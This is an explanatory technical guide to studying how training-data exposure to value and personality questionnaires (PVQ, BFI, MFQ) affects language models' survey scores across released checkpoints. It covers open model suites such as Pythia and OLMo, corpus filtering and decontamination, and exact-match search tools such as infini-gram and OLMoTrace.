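# Searching open training data for value survey items and relating exposure to score changes across model checkpoints

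## What value surveys measure and how training text can distort them

Researchers often measure a language model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The model rates statements about helping others, obeying rules or getting rich, and the researchers combine its ratings into a profile. Many of these questionnaires are on the public web, where developers get much of their training text, so a model may have been trained on a survey before researchers test it with that survey. A few developers release their models together with the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can then search the text for the survey, work out when the model was trained on it, and compare that timing with changes in the model's answers.

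### Pretraining, tokens and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer feeds a large body of text, the corpus, through the network in batches. For each batch, the training program finds the probability *p* the network gave to each token that actually came next, averages −log *p* over the batch, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this average. Each such round is a step, and a full run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

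A model has "read" a page only in the sense that the page's tokens passed through the network in a training batch and the weights shifted slightly to make that sequence of tokens more probable. One page among billions usually has little effect, but repetition strengthens it.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a known training step. Any difference between the checkpoints at steps 20,000 and 60,000 comes from training on the batches in between, so checkpoints help trace a change to its source. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. If each word counts as one token, "help the people around her" is a 5-gram. Searching a corpus for a survey question mostly means looking for long n-grams from that question.

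### Items, scales and scoring keys

A value instrument is a questionnaire or set of test items that measures values, moral views, personality or opinions, and an item is one of its statements or questions. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, defines values in the strict sense as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide people's lives. Many studies of models borrow this definition. Schwartz distinguishes ten values, and the most important for what follows is benevolence, which is care for the welfare of the people one deals with regularly.

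Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values indirectly. Each item briefly describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The full version has 40 of these portraits. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses in some 30 countries. Item 12 of that version, in the wording for women, begins "It's very important to her to help the people around her", and a second sentence adds that she wants to care for their well-being. The six answers run from 1, "Very much like me", to 6, "Not like me at all".

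Item 12 counts towards benevolence, along with item 18, on loyalty to friends. Because a raw 1 means the closest resemblance, GESIS recommends inverting the scale first, so that an answer *r* becomes 7 − *r*. The benevolence score is the average of the two inverted answers. Someone who answers 2 to item 12 and 1 to item 18 gets (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5. Some people rate nearly every portrait as like themselves, so for comparing priorities a further step, centring, subtracts the respondent's average over all 21 items. If that average is 4.3, the centred benevolence score is 1.2.

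In people, value survey scores are somewhat related to behavior. Schwartz describes a money-sharing game with 90 participants who had filled in an older questionnaire of his. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, compared with 35–43% in the other groups. We can't assume that a language model's scores are related to its behavior in the same way.

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) measures personality, but researchers give it to models for much the same reasons as value surveys. It has 44 short descriptions, which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Item 2, "Tends to find fault with others", counts towards agreeableness but is reverse-scored, so an answer *r* becomes 6 − *r* and strong agreement earns a 1. *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a university handout with the items and the scoring on adjoining pages, lists this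 item as "2R" in its scoring lines, where R means reverse-scored. The scoring key is the rule that assigns items to dimensions and turns answers into numbers.

Reverse scoring limits the effect of agreeing with every item. Agreeableness has five plain items and four reversed ones, so a respondent who answers 5 throughout gets (5 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 9, or about 3.2, close to the midpoint of 3. The PVQ has no reversed items, so a respondent who answers "Very much like me" throughout gets the maximum on all ten values, and only centring reveals this.

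Other families of instrument are also common in work on models. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) asks how relevant cruelty, disloyalty or disgust is to the respondent's moral judgements, and the answers give five scores from 0 to 30. The World Values Survey includes questions on whether people prioritise economic and physical security over self-expression and quality of life. *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research* (Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz, 2012) names this approach and Schwartz's as the two dominant ones in the social sciences.

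Labelled moral datasets differ from value surveys in that a model's score is the share of human labels it matches. ETHICS, for example, pairs short scenarios with labels such as acceptable or wrong. Such labels can be unreliable. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took a sample from ValueNet, a dataset in which annotators had marked the values they saw in descriptions of behaviour. They asked people how close each text was to their own thoughts and compared these ratings with the raters' own value scores. The comparison supported the labels of only 5% of the items.

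### One rising score, four explanations

Suppose a model's benevolence score on the 21-item PVQ rises from 3.6 at step 20,000 to 4.9 at step 60,000 (these numbers are invented). The average among the European Social Survey's respondents is 4.96, so the model has gone from weakly endorsing benevolence to endorsing it at a roughly average level. What caused the change?

The model may have changed its disposition, meaning its tendency to favour certain evaluative answers across wordings and contexts. Between the two steps, training on novels, advice columns and forum threads in which people praise kindness could have led it to favour the kind answer wherever one was available. The score should then also rise on reworded items and on everyday dilemmas that don't resemble a questionnaire. In all four explanations, training text causes the change in score, but this is the only one in which the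 survey itself plays no part.

The training text may also contain the survey items without any answers, perhaps in the appendix of a thesis. Familiarity with the wording can change the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations, but a list of statements alone gives no obvious reason to expect more agreement or more disagreement. Any effect should be tied to the original wording.

Exposure to an answer key is more worrying. For a survey, this has to include any text that links an item to an answer or a score, not just an official key. The GESIS page, for example, contains the 21 items, the scoring key and the average answer to each item. A model that learned these associations would drift towards 4.8 on item 12 and towards 3.1 on the item about being rich. It could also learn errors. The page's table of norms gives 3.54 for security, but the two security items average about 4.8,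 and 3.54 is the average for the two power items.

The key can have an influence even if it contains no numbers. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) repeat a concern from earlier work that models may reproduce the profiles expected from the scientific literature. A textbook chapter on benevolence might be enough to cause this if the model also connects the item with the chapter.

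The most mundane explanation is that the model could not yet handle a questionnaire at step 20,000. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) examined models' answers to the American Community Survey and found that all of them strongly favoured whichever answer was labelled A. After averaging over every possible order of the answers, the study found that base models, which have had only pretraining, spread their probability almost evenly across the options. Those models are old now, but an early checkpoint may well behave the same way. On a six-point scale, an even spread gives an average of 3.5, and the invented model's 3.6 is barely different. Its rise to 4.9 could simply mean that it has begun to connect the statement with the options, so that its score now reflects a leaning it already had.

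The preference for A can also produce a high score by itself. If A stands for "Very much like me", a model that always picks A scores 6 on every value, including benevolence. Centring exposes this artefact because every centred score is then zero, but it does not correct for a model handling some items better than others.

More than one of these explanations can be true at the same time. A page with items, answers and a key also shows a completed rating scale, so a model could learn both the format and the answers from it. A model's answers might also become kinder in general during the same stretch of training in which it is trained on the PVQ. A rise in the score alone does not show which of these explanations apply.

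### How a leaked survey differs from a leaked exam

Contamination is a change in a test score caused by the model having read the test or its answer key in training. An exam question has a correct answer, and a model that has read both may answer correctly without being able to solve the problem. Contamination therefore raises an exam score or leaves it unchanged, unless the leak contains wrong answers, so a researcher who suspects a leak knows the score may be too high. The same is true of labelled datasets such as ETHICS.

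Most survey items have no correct answer. The MFQ has two exceptions, which are attention checks; one asks whether being good at maths matters to right and wrong. A 6 on item 12 is no better than a 3, so exposure does not inherently raise or lower a model's score. Exposure to the published average of 4.84 would raise the score of a model at 3.6 and lower the score of a model at 5.8. A researcher who assumed that contamination inflates benevolence scores would misread the second change as a decline in the model's benevolence.

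Even a single document can describe several score patterns. The MFQ sheet by Graham and colleagues gives the average politically moderate American's score for harm and care as 20.2 out of 30, or about 3.4 per item on the 0–5 scale. According to the sheet, liberals generally score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives show the opposite pattern. If the sheet shifts a model's scores at all, the direction may depend on the sort of respondent the prompt leads the model to imitate.

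Related surveys also number their answers in opposite directions. In the European Social Survey's PVQ, a raw 1 means "Very much like me"; in the short PVQ-based inventories in the Gosling Lab's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, it means "not at all like me". Strong agreement is a 5 on the 44-item BFI but a 1 on GESIS's ten-item version, the *BFI-10*. A 1 beside "is generally trusting" therefore records distrust on the 44-item form and trust on the ten-item form. If a model learned the digit from one form and was tested on the other, its score would shift the wrong way. Someone therefore has to read the matching document to determine which way its scale runs.

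### What released training data adds

A closed model's developer keeps the training corpus and intermediate checkpoints private, so researchers can do little except test the finished model. Recall tests check whether the model can complete a survey item or name the dimension it belongs to. The contamination study by Han and colleagues applied these tests to 21 models and found strong signs of familiarity with the items. However, the tests don't show when a model encountered the items or whether that exposure changed its scores. The study leaves the question of score changes to future work, and the researchers had no truly uncontaminated model as a baseline.

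Another option is to write new items. Han and colleagues built *Value Portrait* from real questions that people had put to chatbots, forums and an advice columnist, and found that 44 models generally ranked benevolence, security and self-direction above tradition, power and achievement. These results are better evidence of the models' dispositions than scores on a well-known questionnaire, but they cannot show how the models came to rank benevolence high or how exposure affected their scores on the older surveys.

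When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for survey items and check whether each match is a bare list of items or a page that also gives averages. If the developer has also published the order of the batches, they can find the step at which the model was trained on that text. A checkpoint from before that step is the closest available approximation to an unexposed version of the same model. Pythia and OLMo are the best-known model families that allow this.

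Researchers first choose a model suite with public training data and checkpoints. They index the corpus so that they can count exact strings, turn the survey into search queries, and read the matches to see which ones contain an answer key. They then determine when each match appeared in training relative to the checkpoints. They give every checkpoint the survey in several wordings and answer orders, along with recall tests. Finally, they relate exposure to the changes in score, using experiments that deliberately alter the training text to judge how large an effect is plausible.

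## Model suites released with their data and checkpoints

To connect a survey page with a change in score, a researcher needs the developer to release the model's weights at many training steps, the exact training text, the order in which that text was used, and the training code. The code records how documents became batches and lets the researcher rerun part of the training with altered text.

Few developers release all four. Many "open" models are only open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the finished weights but keeps the data private. Checkpoints used to be scarce too. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared the common model suites, which are families of related models in several sizes. Among the older suites, GPT-Neo offered the most checkpoints, with 30 per model, while BLOOM offered eight and OPT two.

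### Pythia

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia to fill this gap. The suite has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). All of them train on the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets, and see the text in the same order. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step.

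The models train on the data in the same order, so a survey page that falls in step 40,000 for the smallest model falls in the same step for the largest. Researchers can therefore compare how models of different sizes respond to that page. Biderman and colleagues also supply the tokenized data files and a script that rebuilds the batches, so anyone can print the text used at a given step.

They urge researchers to count with these tools rather than with a downloaded copy of the Pile. The Pile holds 334 billion tokens and the training runs stop at 300 billion, so about a tenth of it may never have been used in training. A search of the downloaded copy would find a survey page in that tenth even though no Pythia model had trained on it.

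EleutherAI trained every model size a second time on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. This copy has 207 billion tokens, so training went through it about one and a half times. Researchers can use the paired runs to compare models that differ in how often they trained on pages with many copies in the Pile.

### OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has released three generations of a larger suite. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which includes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.46 trillion. The team released hundreds of checkpoints, along with the files needed to reconstruct the data order and the contents of each batch. They also published WIMBD, a tool for inspecting the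 corpus.

That corpus, Dolma, consists mostly of web pages, but it includes 57 billion tokens of academic papers, where survey items are likely to be printed. As with the Pile, a match in Dolma doesn't prove exposure. The models trained on a sample of 2 trillion of Dolma's roughly 2.67 trillion tokens. The 7B model then began a second pass in a new order, so it trained on some pages twice.

OLMo 2 comes in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its training is split into pretraining and midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller, more selected mix of text. For the 7B model, pretraining covers about 4 trillion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 928,646 of pretraining. The Allen Institute repeated midtraining with several random seeds and released each run. The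 seed determines the order of the data, so the same page comes up at a different step in each run. If a score changes just after the page appears in every run, that is much better evidence that the page affected the score than a change in a single run.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds a third training stage. The 7B model trains first on 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix (web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources), then on 100 billion tokens of Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, which is heavy on mathematics, code, question-answer pairs and example instructions, and finally on 50 billion tokens of Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, which includes long documents so that the model learns to handle longer inputs. The team released all intermediate checkpoints.

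The step count restarts at each training stage and the batch size changes, so researchers can easily misjudge how much data came before a checkpoint. A step covers about 4.2 million tokens in the 7B model's pretraining but only 2.1 million in its midtraining. It is even harder to work out when the 32B model was trained on a given page, because the developers ran its midtraining twice, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model doesn't correspond to either order, so researchers can only use the separate runs to measure how scores changed after that page.

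Ettinger and colleagues also publish both the mixes, meaning the text the models trained on, and the much larger pools they drew the mixes from. The midtraining pool has 2.19 trillion tokens, and less than 5% of them went into the mix. A search of the pool would therefore return mostly pages that were not used in midtraining.

### Other fully open models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) required models with fairly dense checkpoints. It used Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 7B and two 7B models from the LLM360 project: Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained with more code. It took about 20 checkpoints from each model, all within the first trillion tokens. LLM360 has since released K2-V2, a 70B model. Ettinger and colleagues class K2-V2, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open.

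Two releases from autumn 2026 add to the options. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers every training dataset for download, with reproducible versions, and provides "major" intermediate checkpoints and one set of weights per post-training stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token. Its developers released weights from every major stage, along with data mixtures and training code. They count SmolLM3, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, among earlier fully open releases.

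A model can count as "fully open" even if too few of its checkpoints are released for this method. One checkpoint per stage shows whether a score changed during midtraining, but not whether it changed before or after the model was trained on a particular page. Pythia and the OLMo family remain the best choices for determining that.

| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Data order | Public search index |
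|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | 154 per model; every 1,000 steps, closer at the start | Script rebuilds every batch | Yes |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 2T; 2.46T | Hundreds | Reconstructable from released files | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T in pretraining (7B) | Steps 1,000 to 928,646 in pretraining (7B) | Data and code released | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.93T + 100B + 50B (7B) | All intermediate checkpoints, across three stages | Mixes and code released | |
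| Amber, Crystal | 7B each | | Fairly dense | | |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two models | | "Major" checkpoints, plus each post-training stage | Versioned datasets and code released | |
| Instella-MoE | 16B (2.8B active) | | Every major stage | Mixtures and code released | |

Empty cells mark points that the works cited here do not settle.

### Which survey pages survive filtering

The released text excludes much of the text first collected. For Olmo 3, the developers started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used simple rules and a language filter to cut this to 38.7 billion. Several of these rules probably affect questionnaires, though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

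One rule deletes lines with too many digits, which could strip a scoring key or a table of averages from a page but leave the items. Another drops documents with a lot of internal repetition, which could include an online form that prints the same six answers under each of 21 portraits. The language filter removes most translated versions.

The developers then deleted identical documents, which made up two-thirds of what was left, followed by near-identical ones. They divided the remaining documents into 56 parts and, within each part, deleted passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred at least twice. A PVQ portrait takes up roughly 100 bytes, so five or six in a row can be long enough to be deleted. If two otherwise different pages in the same part print the whole questionnaire, both can lose the list, while a page that quotes only one portrait keeps it. Web text in Olmo 3 may therefore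 contain many scattered items and relatively few complete surveys.

After this deletion, the developers reintroduced some repetition by ranking web pages by quality within each topic and repeating the better ones up to seven times. In their example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% are dropped. A survey page that looks like good educational material could therefore occur once in the pool but seven times in training.

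Much of the midtraining text is synthetic. The developers had one language model write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and another turn posts from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. If one of these sources discussed Schwartz's values, a generated question could link a survey item to its dimension in wording that appears nowhere on the web, and a search for the original item would miss it.

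### Quality filters and leaked tests

Much of the selection depends on a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page so the developer can keep the best. In *Gaperon*, Godey and colleagues (2025) examined whether such classifiers also select leaked tests. They searched the training data of the first two OLMo generations for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They found exact copies of 1% of the questions in the first OLMo's data and 24% in OLMo 2's. One source was an educational website that published many of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. The site was part of DCLM, a quality-filtered web corpus that the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2.

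The two corpora differ in more than their filters, so this comparison can't show that filtering caused the increase. Godey and colleagues also looked at filters separately and report that some tend to raise the share of leaked test items in a training mix. This makes sense because quality filters favor pages of clear questions with worked answers.

The match counts are rough. The search counts some generic phrases as matches, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and misses some real copies because of their formatting. The effect on scores is also hard to determine. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on different data, scored 8.4 points higher. Llama's training data may include the same websites, or the matched questions may be easier.

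*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives another reason to read the matches before drawing conclusions. The paper checked several corpora for runs of 13 words that also appear in tests. For three tests, including MMLU, the overlap was greatest in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value. But the matches came from encyclopedic passages that both the tests and the corpus contained, not from leaked answers.

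None of these studies looked at value surveys. A university handout with the BFI items and their scoring instructions resembles the pages that educational filters favour, so I expect filtering to keep some answer keys that random sampling would miss.

### What decontamination leaves in place

Developers often try to remove tests from their training data, a process called decontamination. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a tool for this called decon. It first breaks every test question into n-grams and stores them in an index. Then it goes through each training document and looks up n-grams at regular intervals, which is fast because almost none of them are in the index. When it finds one, it checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides until a total of 11 lookups have failed to match the question. It then computes an overlap score:

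overlap = (total weight of the question's n-grams found in the passage) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Decon gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. If a question's n-grams have a total weight of 40 and those found in the passage have a total weight of 30, the overlap is 0.75. For tests with answers, the question normally counts for three-quarters of the final score and the answer for one-quarter. If the score passes a threshold, decon removes the whole document.

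The developers ran decon on the midtraining and long-context data but not on the pretraining data, citing evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. They searched only for benchmarks in their own evaluation suite, which covers mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and reading comprehension but includes no value survey. *FLUX* (2026) reports running decon on a whole pretraining pool of about 62 million documents and removing 243 of them. It describes the result as contamination-free, but the check covered only nine benchmarks, none of which was a value survey.

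A page with the PVQ and its scoring key would therefore pass through decon unless it also contained a benchmark question. It could remain even in the midtraining data, where it may have the most influence. A survey researcher can therefore learn almost nothing from the word "decontaminated" in a model's documentation. But this gap also makes the method possible, because there would be no exposure to study if a developer had removed every survey.

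Decon is public, so a researcher could add a survey to its index, entering each item as a question and its key as the answer. This should work reasonably well for the PVQ's two-sentence portraits but would work badly for BFI phrases such as "is generally trusting". Decon lowers the scores of short matches unless they are perfect, so it might count an unrelated page containing those three words as a leak.

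Finding leaked test material in the training data doesn't show whether it affected the scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without decontamination, and removing the leaked material lowered some benchmark scores but not others. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it when trained without the leaked copies. Marin's developers had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test. A leaked survey might also have little effect if the researcher formats it differently from the leaked copy.

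### Size, language and post-training

The suites with the best records are small or old. Pythia's models have at most 12 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens, and the smaller ones may be unable to show the effect a researcher is looking for. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on their tasks began to correlate with how often relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. If a 160-million-parameter model's benevolence score stays flat after it trains on the PVQ, that is weak evidence about larger models.

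Olmo 3 is more capable but has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, a span that covers the first 4.2 billion tokens of training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues regretted this gap because they were studying how models acquire grammar. The gap matters less for surveys, since a model at that stage can hardly follow a prompt.

Most of the training data is in English. The Pile is an English collection, and Olmo 3's web filter keeps only pages that it identifies as English. These suites therefore can't be used to study the effect of exposure to the French or Polish version of the PVQ. For French, a possible starting point is the Gaperon models, which were trained on English and French.

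Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, is the least well recorded part of training. It usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used all seven released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo 2 and Pythia through pretraining but switched to models based on Meta's Llama for the later stages. Llama's pretraining data is private, so nobody can search it for the survey. With the stage-by-stage weights of Apertus 1.5 and Instella-MoE, a researcher can at least see whether a benevolence score changed during fine-tuning on conversations or only later, during reinforcement learning.

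## How a corpus index counts exact matches

After choosing a model suite, a researcher counts how often the wording of each survey item occurs in the training corpus. This number, the item's corpus count, includes only exact matches (passages identical to the query), so it excludes reworded or translated versions of the item. It can also be higher than the model's exposure, since training may not use the whole corpus.

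The simplest way to get the count is to read the corpus from beginning to end. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the searchable training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token that is 9.2 terabytes, which a disk delivering 1.2 gigabytes per second would need more than two hours to read. One pass could search for all 21 PVQ portraits. But one search is rarely enough, and repeating it with a different comma or pronoun would take another two hours.

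A precomputed table of counts doesn't solve the problem either. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of every 5-gram in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 terabytes, and that such tables grow almost exponentially as the n-grams get longer. A PVQ portrait has roughly 25 tokens, so a table that covered whole portraits would be much larger.

### Sorting every suffix

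Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and Min's team built, uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The word "banana", followed by an end mark #, has seven suffixes. The table below lists them in alphabetical order, with # ordered before every letter.

| Row | Start position | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | # | a |
| 1 | 5 | a# | n |
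| 2 | 3 | ana# | n |
| 3 | 1 | anana# | b |
| 4 | 0 | banana# | # |
| 5 | 4 | na# | a |
| 6 | 2 | nana# | a |

The suffix array is the column of start positions: 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. To count "ana", the program looks for suffixes that begin with "ana". These are next to each other because the suffixes are sorted, so the program only has to find the first row of the block, row 2, and the first row after it, row 4. The count is 4 − 2 = 2. The matches start at positions 3 and 1, which are the entries in rows 2 and 3.

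The program finds each end of the block by binary search. It compares the query with the middle row, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. The Pile index has 383 billion rows, so reaching any one of them takes at most 39 halvings. Doubling the size of the corpus adds one halving. A lookup takes O(L + log N) time, where L is the query length and N the corpus length.

Infini-gram sorts tokens instead of the letters used in the example. Each token takes two bytes and its entry in the suffix array takes five, so the index needs seven bytes per token. The index can stay on disk during a search. On RedPajama, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, an average count takes less than 20 milliseconds, and a query of 1,000 tokens takes about as long as one of five tokens. Sorting RedPajama beforehand took about 48 hours on a machine with 128 processors and a tebibyte of memory.

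Each matching row points to a position in the corpus, so the program can also retrieve the documents. It looks up the position in a list of document boundaries and returns the surrounding text and any details the index includes, such as the source or web address.

### A smaller index that works backwards

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second engine that needs much less storage. Its index of the Pile takes up 588 gigabytes, compared with about 2.7 terabytes for infini-gram's. In general, the index is 0.44 times the size of the original text. The saving comes from the FM-index, a data structure commonly used in genetics to search long DNA sequences.

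An FM-index keeps the last column of the table, which holds the letter before each suffix, and discards the original text and most of the suffix array. From top to bottom, this column is "annb#aa", the Burrows–Wheeler transform of "banana#". The transform tends to group identical letters together, and a program can reverse it to recover the text. Infini-gram mini stores the transform in compressed form and can still quickly count how many times a letter occurs above any row.

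Searching relies on a property called last-to-first mapping. The first *a* in the last column is the same letter of the text as the first *a* at the start of a suffix, the second matches the second, and so on for every letter. If row *i* has the letter *c* in its last column, the suffix that begins with that *c* is in

row = (number of letters in the text that sort before *c*) + (number of *c*'s in the last column above row *i*)

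The program uses this to read a query from right to left. For "ana", it starts with the suffixes that begin with *a*, in rows 1 to 3. The letters before them are *n*, *n* and *b*, so "na" occurs twice. Five letters sort before *n*, so the formula maps these two occurrences to rows 5 and 6. Both rows have an *a* in the last column, which leads to rows 2 and 3, so "ana" also occurs twice. The program doesn't need the original text to count these matches.

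Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, so to locate a match it steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored entry. Suppose the small example stored only rows 0, 3 and 6. From row 2, one step back leads to row 6, whose stored position is 2. Adding the one step gives position 3, where that "ana" begins.

Counting a 100-byte query, about the length of a PVQ portrait, takes 0.7 seconds on the Pile and 2.9 seconds on the much larger DCLM-baseline. Showing 3,000 bytes of text around a match takes longer, 1.9 seconds on the Pile and 4.5 seconds on DCLM-baseline, because the program has to rebuild the passage character by character. These delays hardly matter for a survey with a few dozen items.

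A bigger drawback is that the index can't efficiently search for two phrases that occur near each other. To find pages where an item appears near the word "benevolence", the program would have to locate every occurrence of both and compare their positions, which Xu and colleagues consider impractical. A researcher can instead retrieve the text around each item match and search it for "benevolence" with a short script. If the item has 80 matches in DCLM-baseline, this takes about six minutes.

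### Searching by word

WIMBD (What's In My Big Data), the inspection tool that the Allen Institute released with the first OLMo, relies on Elasticsearch. This general-purpose search engine keeps, for each word, a list of the documents containing it. Elasticsearch finds pages with both "benevolence" and "loyal" by comparing the lists for the two words, which can be any distance apart on the page. For an exact phrase, it must also check that the words occur in the right order. By default, it ignores capitals and most punctuation, which helps when websites have retyped a questionnaire.

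Xu and colleagues report that WIMBD indexed 35 terabytes of text and that the index took up about twice as much space as the text. They also cite WIMBD's finding that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates. Twelve matches for a survey item may therefore be twelve copies of one handout. A model can still train on it twelve times, but every copy contains the same scoring key, including any errors.

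### Starting from the model's output

OLMoTrace takes a model's response and finds passages in it that also occur word for word in the training data. If OLMo 2 justified a PVQ answer with a sentence from a web page about Schwartz's theory, OLMoTrace could find that page without the researcher having to guess what wording to search for.

The search uses an infini-gram index and needs only one lookup to find the longest match starting at each position in the response. The program looks up the text from that position to the end of the response. The corpus almost never contains all of this text, but the lookup still ends between two neighbouring suffixes, one of which shares the longest possible beginning with the text. In the banana table, "anab" falls between "ana#" and "anana#", so the longest match is "ana".

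The program then narrows the results down:

1. It keeps the longest matching spans. A span can't begin or end in the middle of a word, and it can contain a full stop or a line break only at its end.
2. It multiplies together how common each token in a span is and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
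3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans and documents that it has retrieved more than once.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the prompt and the response.

In a test on 98 conversations, the responses averaged 458 tokens, which left 23 spans per response. The main part of the search took 4.5 seconds.

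Ai2's post *Going beyond open data* describes one use of OLMoTrace. The 13B model's output gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the later date in post-training examples, and the developers removed such dates from the 32B model's post-training data. The *OLMoTrace* paper nevertheless warns against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output, since the tool only establishes that the words are the same.

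OLMoTrace is a poor tool for counting survey items. It returns at most ten documents per span, so ten results could mean ten matches or ten thousand. A span cannot continue past a full stop, so every two-sentence PVQ portrait is split in two. A changed pronoun also breaks the match. If the response has the women's wording of item 12 and the web page has the men's, the longest shared pieces are fragments such as "to help the people around", which occur on many unrelated pages.

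*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same problem with code. After variables were renamed, OLMoTrace did much worse than the competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name split a long match into short ones that many files shared. OLMoTrace is better suited to longer responses in ordinary prose, and *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to look for copied text in OLMo 2's moral reasoning.

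### The queries a survey search needs

Infini-gram is free to use through a website and an API. Its documentation, *API Endpoint*, describes nine query types, and a survey search mainly uses three of them.

A count query returns the number of times a string occurs, which is always exact for a single string. To search for documents, one query finds the matching rows and another returns the text at any of those rows. By default the service returns up to 1,000 tokens per document, and the user can raise this limit to 10,000. That should be enough to check whether a page with item 12 also has a scoring key.

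An AND query, such as "help the people around her" AND "benevolence", counts places where two strings occur close together. The user can also join alternatives with OR, which the engine evaluates before AND, the reverse of the usual order.

By default the two strings must be within 100 tokens of each other, which is too narrow for many questionnaires. In the 21-item PVQ, nine portraits follow item 12. At 25 tokens each they take up about 225 tokens, so the default search would not match item 12 with a scoring key printed below the last item. Users can widen the window to 1,000 tokens. In infini-gram's *Python Package*, which documents the version for local use, the wider window raises the number of times "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together in the Pile's small validation set from 6 to 14.

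AND counts also become unreliable when one of the strings is common. If a string has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random sample of 50,000 and estimates the total from it. In an example from the same documentation, the default settings give an estimate of 982,128 for "this" AND "that" in the validation set, but the exact number is 480,107. Raising the limit to 500,000 gives an estimate of 430,527.

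Counts are even less reliable for rare combinations. If "benevolence" has a million matches in a corpus and three of them are next to item 12, a sample of 5% of the matches has an 86% chance of missing all three, in which case the engine reports zero. A flag on each AND result shows whether the count is approximate. The online service lets users raise the limit to 500,000, and the local version has no fixed limit. Since few pages will contain the item, it is often simpler to retrieve them all and search them for the common word.

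Another query type lists the tokens that come directly after a string and how often each one occurs. In one of the infini-gram paper's examples, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times and "Approach" follows every time. A researcher could run this query on the last few words of a BFI item. If the next token is often a digit, some of the matches probably come from pages with scores or item numbers, and those are worth reading first.

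### Token boundaries and capital letters

Infini-gram converts a query into tokens and finds only passages that are tokenized the same way. Searching for "a" counts occurrences of the separate word "a", not every occurrence of the letter. A query that stops partway through a word may therefore find nothing, even though the full word is in the corpus.

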